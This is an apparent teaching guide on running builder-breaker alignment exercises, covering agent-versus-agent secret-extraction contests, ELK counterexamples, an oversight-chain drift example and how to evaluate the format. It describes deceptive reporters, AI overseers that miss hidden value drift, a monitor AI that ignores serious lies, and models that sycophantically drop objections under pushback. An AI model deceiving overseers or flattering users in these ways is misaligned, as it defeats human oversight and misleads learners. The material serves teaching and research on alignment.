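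Each team has 30 minutes to get an agent to build a small web application, such as a notes service with a login. The application must satisfy five properties, one of which is that it never reveals a secret string planted inside it. Teams then spend two hours using their agents to attack each other's applications, half an hour fixing their own, and half an hour discussing what happened. (The introductory talk in GWU's *Build-it / Break-it / Fix-it* instead allots 90 minutes each to building and breaking.) The designers would rather shorten the repairs than lose the discussion, because they think the discussion is when participants absorb the lesson.

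The rules for breakers are the most useful part for an alignment teacher. A break counts only if it violates one of the five properties through the application's normal interface, so an agent that finds the secret by reading a file does not score. The breaker's report must include repeatable steps and a sentence or two on why the application failed. A confirmed break earns 10 points, or 15 if it is serious, and the target loses 5. The value of a second report of the same flaw halves about every five minutes. Builders get credit for a fix only after the team that found the flaw has retested it.

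Alignment workshops could easily copy that last rule. In most of them the builder decides whether her own repair has worked, but under GWU's rule she would have to satisfy the breaker, who knows what he meant. The instructions also warn against repairs that are too narrow. If an agent fixes a leak by blocking any text that begins with the secret's label, the team should be able to say whether this also blocks a secret that the application has encoded in another form.

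Preparing the exercise takes about three working days, though other universities can reuse the software. GWU doesn't appear to have published any measure of what participants learned. The introductory talk also offers smaller versions, down to a 15-minute discussion. According to the talk, the research evidence is strongest when a course uses at least two of the talk's four teaching ideas. The contest data can't really support that claim, because the contests never varied those ideas separately.

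A language model that attacks an ELK proposal gets no quick feedback on whether its counterexample works, unlike an agent that attacks a web application and either extracts the secret or doesn't. The model can fluently describe a deceptive reporter that would in fact make errors in training, and a beginner may not notice. Models also tend to drop objections when the user pushes back and to agree with plans the user seems proud of, which makes them poor devil's advocates. A builder may think she has refuted a counterexample when the model has only stopped defending it.

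The early rounds also make it hard to judge a language model's quality as a breaker. The ELK report has been online since 2021, so a model that produces the human simulator may be recalling it. This hardly matters for a student on round two, because a correct counterexample is useful wherever it comes from. Before using a model on a new proposal, an instructor should test it. She could give it a proposal that isn't in the ELK report and whose flaw she knows. She could then give it a sound objection and a bad one, such as the thief who replaces the diamond's atoms over many years, and see whether it defends the sound one under pressure and withdraws the bad one. The test takes perhaps half an hour, and she should repeat it when the model changes.

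A strong model creates a different problem, because it does the learner's work. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a field experiment on this, published in 2025, with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some students practised with a chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a version that teachers had helped design to give hints and hold back answers, and the rest with their usual books and notes. During practice, the first group scored 48% higher than the students without a chatbot, and the second group 127% higher. When everyone then took an exam without help, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without one, while students who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same.

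The chatbot in that experiment is several generations old, but a better one would make copying more tempting. The more careful version mostly avoided harm but did not improve exam results, so a teacher shouldn't expect much from good prompts alone. School mathematics also differs from the game, since its exercises have answers that a student can copy. The nearest equivalent in the game is a student who pastes in a proposal, reads the model's counterexample and feels that she has played a round. Reading a counterexample is somewhat useful, but she could have read a better one in the ELK report.

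As with ARC's written rounds, the student should make her own attack before she sees the model's. The model can then ask her questions about it, such as what the reporter in her counterexample would answer on an easy training case. The roles can also be reversed, since models can produce plausible proposals quickly and a new breaker needs flawed ones to practice on. A bad proposal from the model only gives the student an easy round, whereas a bad counterexample may teach her something false.

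### Comparing the four

| Opponent | Counterexamples | Cost | Pressure on the learner | What she still does alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A peer | Good on obvious gaps, weak on shared misunderstandings | No extra staff, but half the players are breaking at any time | Mild, unless the class keeps score or tempers rise | Judges whether a counterexample works, if both players are beginners |
| The instructor | The best available on rounds with known answers | High, with one builder at a time | High, and students may give in too early | Little, unless the instructor holds back |
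| Oneself | No better than her own knowledge | None | None from other people, so she can stop when it gets hard | Everything |
| A language model | Fast and plentiful, but unreliable on new proposals | Low, plus the time to check it | Low, since she can ignore it or talk it round | Makes her own attempt first, then checks the reply |

Playing against oneself looks worst in the table, yet Christiano and Soares both did a lot of it. They already knew many more ways for a proposal to fail than a beginner does. A lone beginner is also much like the groups that all started with the same wrong candidate. She should still attack her own proposal before showing it to anybody, because this takes little effort and removes the easy objections. Waiting a day between writing the plan and attacking it may help, though this is only common sense.

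Peers are the obvious choice for most of a session, with two or three breakers to each builder if there are enough students. Several breakers can divide the search for flaws, and at least one is more likely to sincerely doubt the plan. A language model can supply proposals, or a second opinion after the students have written theirs.

The instructor is probably more useful as a judge than as a breaker. In the security contests, software rejected more than half of the breakers' claims, but in an alignment class only somebody who knows the material can judge them. One instructor can move between five or six groups, rule on disputed counterexamples and have the builders name the step that failed. She can't also play the breaker in every group, and if she is both breaker and judge in one, the builder has nobody to appeal to.

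## Running a session and testing whether it taught anything

A first builder-breaker session fits into 90 minutes if everyone works on one narrow problem and the facilitator keeps to the schedule. The plan below suits six to fifteen people in groups of three. Nobody has tested it as a whole, though most of its parts come from existing courses or from research on debriefing.

| Start | Minutes | What happens |
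|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 10 | Everyone reads a page of background and asks questions |
| 0:10 | 7 | Each person writes a proposal alone and estimates the chance that it would work |
| 0:17 | 15 | First round, with one builder and two breakers in each group |
| 0:32 | 15 | Second round on the repaired proposal, which one of the breakers now defends |
| 0:47 | 3 | Break, while groups finish their written records |
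| 0:50 | 35 | Debrief with the whole class |
| 1:25 | 5 | Each person writes down one lesson and a new estimate |

### The problem and the background page

The problem should take one sentence to state and have known replies that the facilitator can prepare. "How could people oversee an AI system much cleverer than themselves?" meets both conditions, and beginners can suggest answers without having read much. A group that starts from "How do we prevent an AI disaster?" can spend its first round deciding which disaster to discuss.

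The forum writer tsvibt, who worked on alignment theory for about a decade, recommends in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* that beginners mainly attack full proposals for a safe and useful AI rather than start with narrow problems. The post argues that otherwise they won't learn about "shell games", which presumably means plans that look sound only because the difficulty has moved to a part nobody is examining. Demski similarly argues in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that people who pick one sub-problem can't be confident that solving it will contribute to any overall plan.

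The oversight question is a compromise, since a good answer to it would be a large part of a full plan. A course with several sessions can start there and move on to whole plans. Students should probably play often, because tsvibt also advises people to play five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. However, tsvibt admits to giving no evidence for this advice.

The background page should explain what builders and breakers do, show one complete round on a different problem, and define what counts as defeating a proposal. It should also set the assumptions that players would otherwise change to suit themselves. For the oversight question, these might be that each new AI is a little cleverer than the last, that overseers can reward only what they can see, and that no treaty will stop rival companies.

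Barak found that reading before class worked well at Harvard, where students commented on the text on a shared website and he could see what confused them. Not everyone left useful comments, though, so it is safer to set aside ten minutes of the session for reading the page.

### The two rounds

Participants write alone first, as they do in BlueDot Impact's sessions, so that the most confident speaker doesn't choose the topic for everyone and each group has three proposals to choose from. The group should play the most specific one. The estimates help the facilitator choose people who doubt the plan as breakers, and she will need the estimates again at the end.

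Each round has four parts:

1. A breaker restates the proposal until the builder agrees that he has it right (2 minutes).
2. Each breaker writes a counterexample alone (3 minutes).
3. The group argues about whether the counterexamples work (6 minutes).
4. The group writes a repair together (4 minutes).

Restating the proposal takes little time and keeps the breakers from attacking a misreading of it. In a stricter version from BlueDot Impact's course, one participant explains an approach to a second, who then explains it to the class from memory while the first says whether the account is accurate.

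In the second round, the original builder has to look for faults in the plan she has just defended, a swap of sides borrowed from constructive controversy. BlueDot Impact's facilitators message pairs to tell them to swap roles, and leave them where they are to save time. In the debrief, the member of each group who hasn't yet been the builder reports for the group.

Each group keeps its own record with four columns: the proposal, the counterexample, the assumption the counterexample defeats, and the repair. Separate records avoid the confusion of Wentworth's single shared list. The assumption column is the most useful one in the debrief, because two groups with quite different proposals may find that the same assumption failed.

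### The debrief

The debrief takes 35 minutes, compared with 30 for the two rounds. Medical training often gives the debrief a larger share of the time. *Pediatric Emergency Medicine Simulation Curriculum* recommends a debrief twice as long as the simulated emergency. The students timed in *Piloting Simulations* spent about 15 minutes on one scenario and about 26 discussing it, and about 14 minutes on another and about 29 discussing it.

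There is good evidence that debriefs help. Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, pooled 61 studies and found an overall improvement of 0.79 standard deviations. *"A debriefer must be neutral" and other debriefing myths* cites an earlier meta-analysis that found an average performance improvement of 20–25%.

These figures support holding a debrief but don't show how long it should be. Abegglen, Greif and colleagues (2022), in *Debriefing interaction patterns and learning outcomes in simulation*, observed 57 debriefings of anaesthesia staff at a Swiss hospital, which lasted 36 minutes on average. Participants rated their own learning higher after longer debriefings. But the researchers didn't assign groups to long or short ones, so other differences between the sessions could explain this.

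Abegglen and colleagues also counted who spoke to whom. In some debriefings, nearly all the talk ran between the instructor and one participant at a time, and people rated their learning at 6.9 out of 10. In others, the participants also talked to each other, and the rating was 7.7. A month later, the kind of debriefing made no significant difference. A facilitator can easily encourage participants to talk to each other by asking one group to answer another before she answers herself.

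With four groups, the 35 minutes could go like this:

- **Reports (12 minutes).** Each group describes its best counterexample and the assumption it defeated.
- **Rulings (8 minutes).** The facilitator says which counterexamples don't work, and why, and explains the strongest known reply to at least one proposal.
- **Patterns (10 minutes).** The class looks for assumptions that failed in several groups. It then tries to state a general rule of the form "no proposal can work unless it does this", and looks for a proposal that breaks the rule. The idea comes from tsvibt, who calls it an inverse of the builder-breaker game.
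- **Likelihood (5 minutes).** Breakers say how probable they think their counterexamples are.

The facilitator should shorten the rounds before shortening the debrief, since most of the correction happens in the debrief. A study group without a facilitator should still hold a debrief. In *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, a randomised pilot, teamwork improved by similar amounts whether a facilitator led the debrief or the trainees ran it themselves, although trainees thought facilitator-led debriefs were more effective. Beginners at the builder-breaker game lack the standard procedure that emergency teams can compare themselves with, so they should choose a problem from the ELK report and compare their record with the published round.

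### An oversight chain, move by move

One branch of the group document *Alignment Game Tree* works well as a prepared round, or as a starting point for anyone who can't think of a proposal. Its plan is for people to oversee a slightly smarter AI, systems like that one to oversee the next, and so on. The players describe this as induction. If overseers at any level can handle the next level up, the chain can reach any level.

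The breaker replies that the AI's values may drift a little at each step, so that no single step looks wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI at 0 wants exactly what people want and an AI at 0.50 would act against them. Each AI drifts 0.01 from its overseers, who can't notice a difference smaller than 0.05. Every AI passes its check, but after 50 steps the drift has reached 0.50. The induction showed only that each AI is close to the one before it.

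The builder answers that there may be a "basin of corrigibility". A corrigible AI accepts correction, and the builder hopes that an AI whose values are nearly right will want to stay near human values, as a ball near the bottom of a bowl rolls back towards it. Suppose each step removes half of the accumulated drift and then adds 0.01. The drift goes from 0.01 to 0.015, then 0.0175, and settles at 0.02, where the half removed equals the amount added. In general, the drift settles at the amount added per step divided by the share removed.

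The breaker then asks why anybody should expect this correction. In the document, he asks how we know that the basin exists. He also asks why each AI wouldn't simply want to be aligned with its immediate overseers, which is a much better move because it describes a specific alternative. If each step removes half of the gap between an AI and its overseers, 0.005 of drift still remains each time and adds up.

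| What each step corrects | Drift after 10 steps | Drift after 50 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.50 | Keeps growing |
| Half of all the drift so far | 0.02 | 0.02 | Stays at 0.02 |
| A hundredth of all the drift so far | 0.10 | 0.39 | Approaches 1.00 |
| Half of the gap from its immediate overseers | 0.05 | 0.25 | Keeps growing |

The builder therefore needs to propose a correction that is strong enough and that pulls towards the original human values. It can only pull towards those values if something in the chain still has an accurate account of them at step 30, when no person can follow what the AI is thinking.

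The group stopped at this point, but a class could continue. The builder might argue that the errors are random, so they partly cancel. Fifty random steps of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.07 (0.01 times the square root of 50), far below 0.50. The breaker could answer that overseers keep the AI systems that look best to them, so the surviving errors will tend to be ones the overseers can't see, and those won't cancel. Students who have played ELK should notice that this resembles the human simulator.

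The facilitator should remind the class that nobody has measured such a drift and that values aren't a single number. The figures are useful only for showing which assumption the argument depends on.

### Common faults

| Fault | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal is vague | The breakers can't say what would count as a failure | Ask what the AI trains on, who checks it and what happens on an ordinary day |
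| The AI has magical powers | The same objection would defeat any proposal | Ask how a person, or ten fast copies of a person, would do it |
| Players break without rebuilding | The repair column is empty | Allow no new proposal until the breakers have attacked a repair |
| Everyone reaches the same few ideas | The groups' records look alike | Give each group a different starting point in the next session |
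| Players stop at the first objection | A round ends within three minutes | Have the builder check the objection against the background page and name the step it defeats before she concedes |
| Learners conclude that nothing works | The final estimates are close to zero for every proposal | Ask what would have to be true for the best proposal to work |

Vagueness is the most common of these faults in the group document. One proposal there reads only "Energy/effort penalty", followed by the question of how to make that operational. In *MATS Models*, Wentworth describes an exercise where one person explains an idea and a partner asks for concrete examples. He tells partners to be really annoying about it, because in his experience almost nobody complains enough. But asking for a formal definition this early can do harm. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Wentworth describes people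 who never get beyond the abstract and others who make an idea precise too early, with a makeshift definition. A facilitator should therefore ask for an example before a definition.

ARC's contest entrants converged on a few ideas, so it isn't a failure of teaching when a class does too. Wentworth guesses that about three-quarters of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. The facilitator can prepare replies to these common ideas, but students should get past them by the second or third session. It also helps if everyone has a spare proposal, because people find it easier to give up a plan when they have another one.

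The last fault is the easiest to miss, because a discouraged student may still play well. The facilitator can check for it by comparing students' estimates from the start and end of the session. She should expect them to fall, and a fall from 60% to 20% may just mean that the student has learned something. If nearly everyone ends near zero, she can return to the oversight chain, which works in the table's second row and fails in the others. The students can then discuss what evidence would show which row is closest to the truth.

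### Comparing players with readers

So far, teachers have judged the format mostly by impression. Wentworth guessed that his summer 2022 programme, which included the game tree among many other exercises, moved the median participant about three years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. He called this impression very tentative and subjective, and he had no comparison group. A fairer test would go like this:

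1. Recruit people who are new to the problem, and give them all the same background page and a short test.
2. Assign them at random to play or to read.
3. Give both sides 90 minutes. The players follow the session plan, while the readers study a written summary of several proposals, how each one fails and why.
4. On the same day, have everyone work alone, without a chatbot, on proposals they haven't seen.
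5. Repeat the test four to six weeks later with new proposals.
6. Have two graders mark all the answers without knowing who played.

The readers and the players need equal time because almost any activity looks good against a shorter one. In 90 minutes the readers will probably cover ten proposals and the players one or two. The organiser shouldn't even this out, since wide coverage is the main advantage of reading and the game has to do better in spite of it. The summary should explain each failure, because a list of conclusions alone would make the game look better than it is.

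The organiser should write new proposals for the test herself, because some people may have read the ELK rounds. One could resemble a proposal from the session, such as another way of getting better labels, and another could come from a different part of alignment. If players improve only on the similar one, they have learned a particular counterexample rather than a general skill. The test should also include an unsound objection for people to judge, because somebody who has learned to reject everything would do well at finding flaws but would also accept the bad objection.

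The later test matters more than the first. An advantage on the same day may only mean that the subject is fresh in the players' minds, since they will have just spent half an hour discussing counterexamples. The organiser can prepare two sets of proposals and have half of each side start with one set and half with the other, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets doesn't look like learning or forgetting.

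She should also record how much people enjoyed the session and how much they think they learned, but keep these ratings out of the main result. It would be a useful finding if the readers felt they had learned more but the players scored higher.

### Marking the answers

For each unseen proposal, people write the best counterexample they can find, the assumption it defeats and a repair. Graders can give up to two points on each line:

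| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | A worry that would fit any proposal | A situation with a step missing | A situation the grader can follow from start to finish |
| Consistent | Contradicts the stated assumptions, or training would have corrected the failure | Unclear | Fits the assumptions and would get through training |
| Assumption | None | Implied | Stated |
| Breadth | The builder escapes by changing one detail | Defeats some close variants | Defeats most close variants |
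| Repair | None, or forbids only the case described | Deals with the underlying weakness | Also states what the repair assumes |

An answer that gets no points for specificity should also get none for consistency or breadth, because there is nothing to check. The breadth criterion follows Demski's advice to breakers.

For example, suppose the proposal is to have a second AI report the first one's lies, and to reward it for each report that people confirm. One person writes, "The second AI might be deceptive too." This objection gets only one point, because all it does is imply that the plan assumes an honest second AI.

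Another person writes that the second AI will report small, visible lies and ignore the rest, because people can't confirm the others, and suggests rewarding it only for reporting serious lies. The counterexample is specific, consistent and broad, since larger rewards or more AI systems wouldn't help. It implies the failed assumption but doesn't state it. The repair earns no points because people still can't confirm the serious lies. The answer scores seven out of ten.

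If the test is to write a whole proposal, graders can use Demski's description of a good argument for safety. The assumptions are explicit, few and plausible, each step is sound, and the conclusion is a guarantee worth having.

Both graders should mark the same 20 answers first and discuss their differences before marking the rest. This might have prevented some of the inconsistency that ARC admitted to in its contest. Players may reveal to the graders that they played by writing "the breaker would say", so everyone should answer under the same printed headings, and somebody who isn't grading should remove such phrases. The organiser should publish the average for each line as well as the total, because players could easily become more specific without getting better at repairs.

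### How many people it takes

A common rule for comparing two sides is to divide 16 by the square of the difference one hopes to detect, measured in standard deviations. This gives the number of people needed on each side for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. For a difference of 0.5, the answer is 16 ÷ 0.25 = 64. For 0.3 it is 16 ÷ 0.09, or about 178. (An exact calculation gives about 176.)

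These numbers are too low when people learn in cohorts. Eight people who share a facilitator and a talkative classmate will tend to get similar results, so they provide less information than eight people taught separately. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variation in scores that lies between cohorts. The sample has to grow by a factor of

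1 + (cohort size − 1) × intraclass correlation

With cohorts of 8 and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35, so the required sample rises from 64 people to about 87. As a rough check on the 0.05, Abegglen and colleagues measured how much people thought they had learned from training. The correlation among people in the same session was about 0.05 immediately afterwards and 0.095 a month later. Test marks might behave differently, but this suggests planning for the higher figure in the later test.

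| Difference in standard deviations | People per side, taught separately | In cohorts of 8, correlation 0.05 | In cohorts of 8, correlation 0.095 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 87 | 107 |
| 0.3 | 178 | 241 | 297 |

Even 87 people per group requires eleven cohorts of players and eleven of readers, more than most courses have. Some people will also miss the later test. At the 69% overall response rate in Abegglen and colleagues' study, the organiser would have to start with about 127 people per group to finish with 87.

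The difference may also be smaller than 0.5. Trying problems before a lesson had an advantage of 0.36, and studying other people's mistakes had one of only 0.136. Before allowing for cohorts, a study needs about 124 people per group if playing beats reading by 0.36, and about 865 if it beats reading by 0.136.

Small studies are therefore easy to misread. With 64 individually taught people in each group, the measured difference is uncertain by about plus or minus 0.35 standard deviations. If the players did 0.1 better, the true difference could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.45, so the result wouldn't show that the game doesn't work.

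The test at the start can reduce the number of participants needed. If people's scores on it have a correlation of 0.6 with their later scores, adjusting for it cuts the required sample by 36%, from 64 to about 41. Having everyone play one week and read the next would reduce the sample further, but that design works for teaching separate topics, and the organiser hopes that playing teaches a general skill. Anyone who gained the skill in the first week would still have it in the second, which would make the comparison unfair.

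A teacher with one class of 16 could detect only a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations or more, far larger than she should expect from these studies. She can still run the test to learn whether the proposals are too hard and whether two graders agree. If several courses used the same background page, test proposals and marking scheme, they could combine their results. A dozen small classes would be enough to give a first answer on whether playing is better than reading by half a standard deviation.
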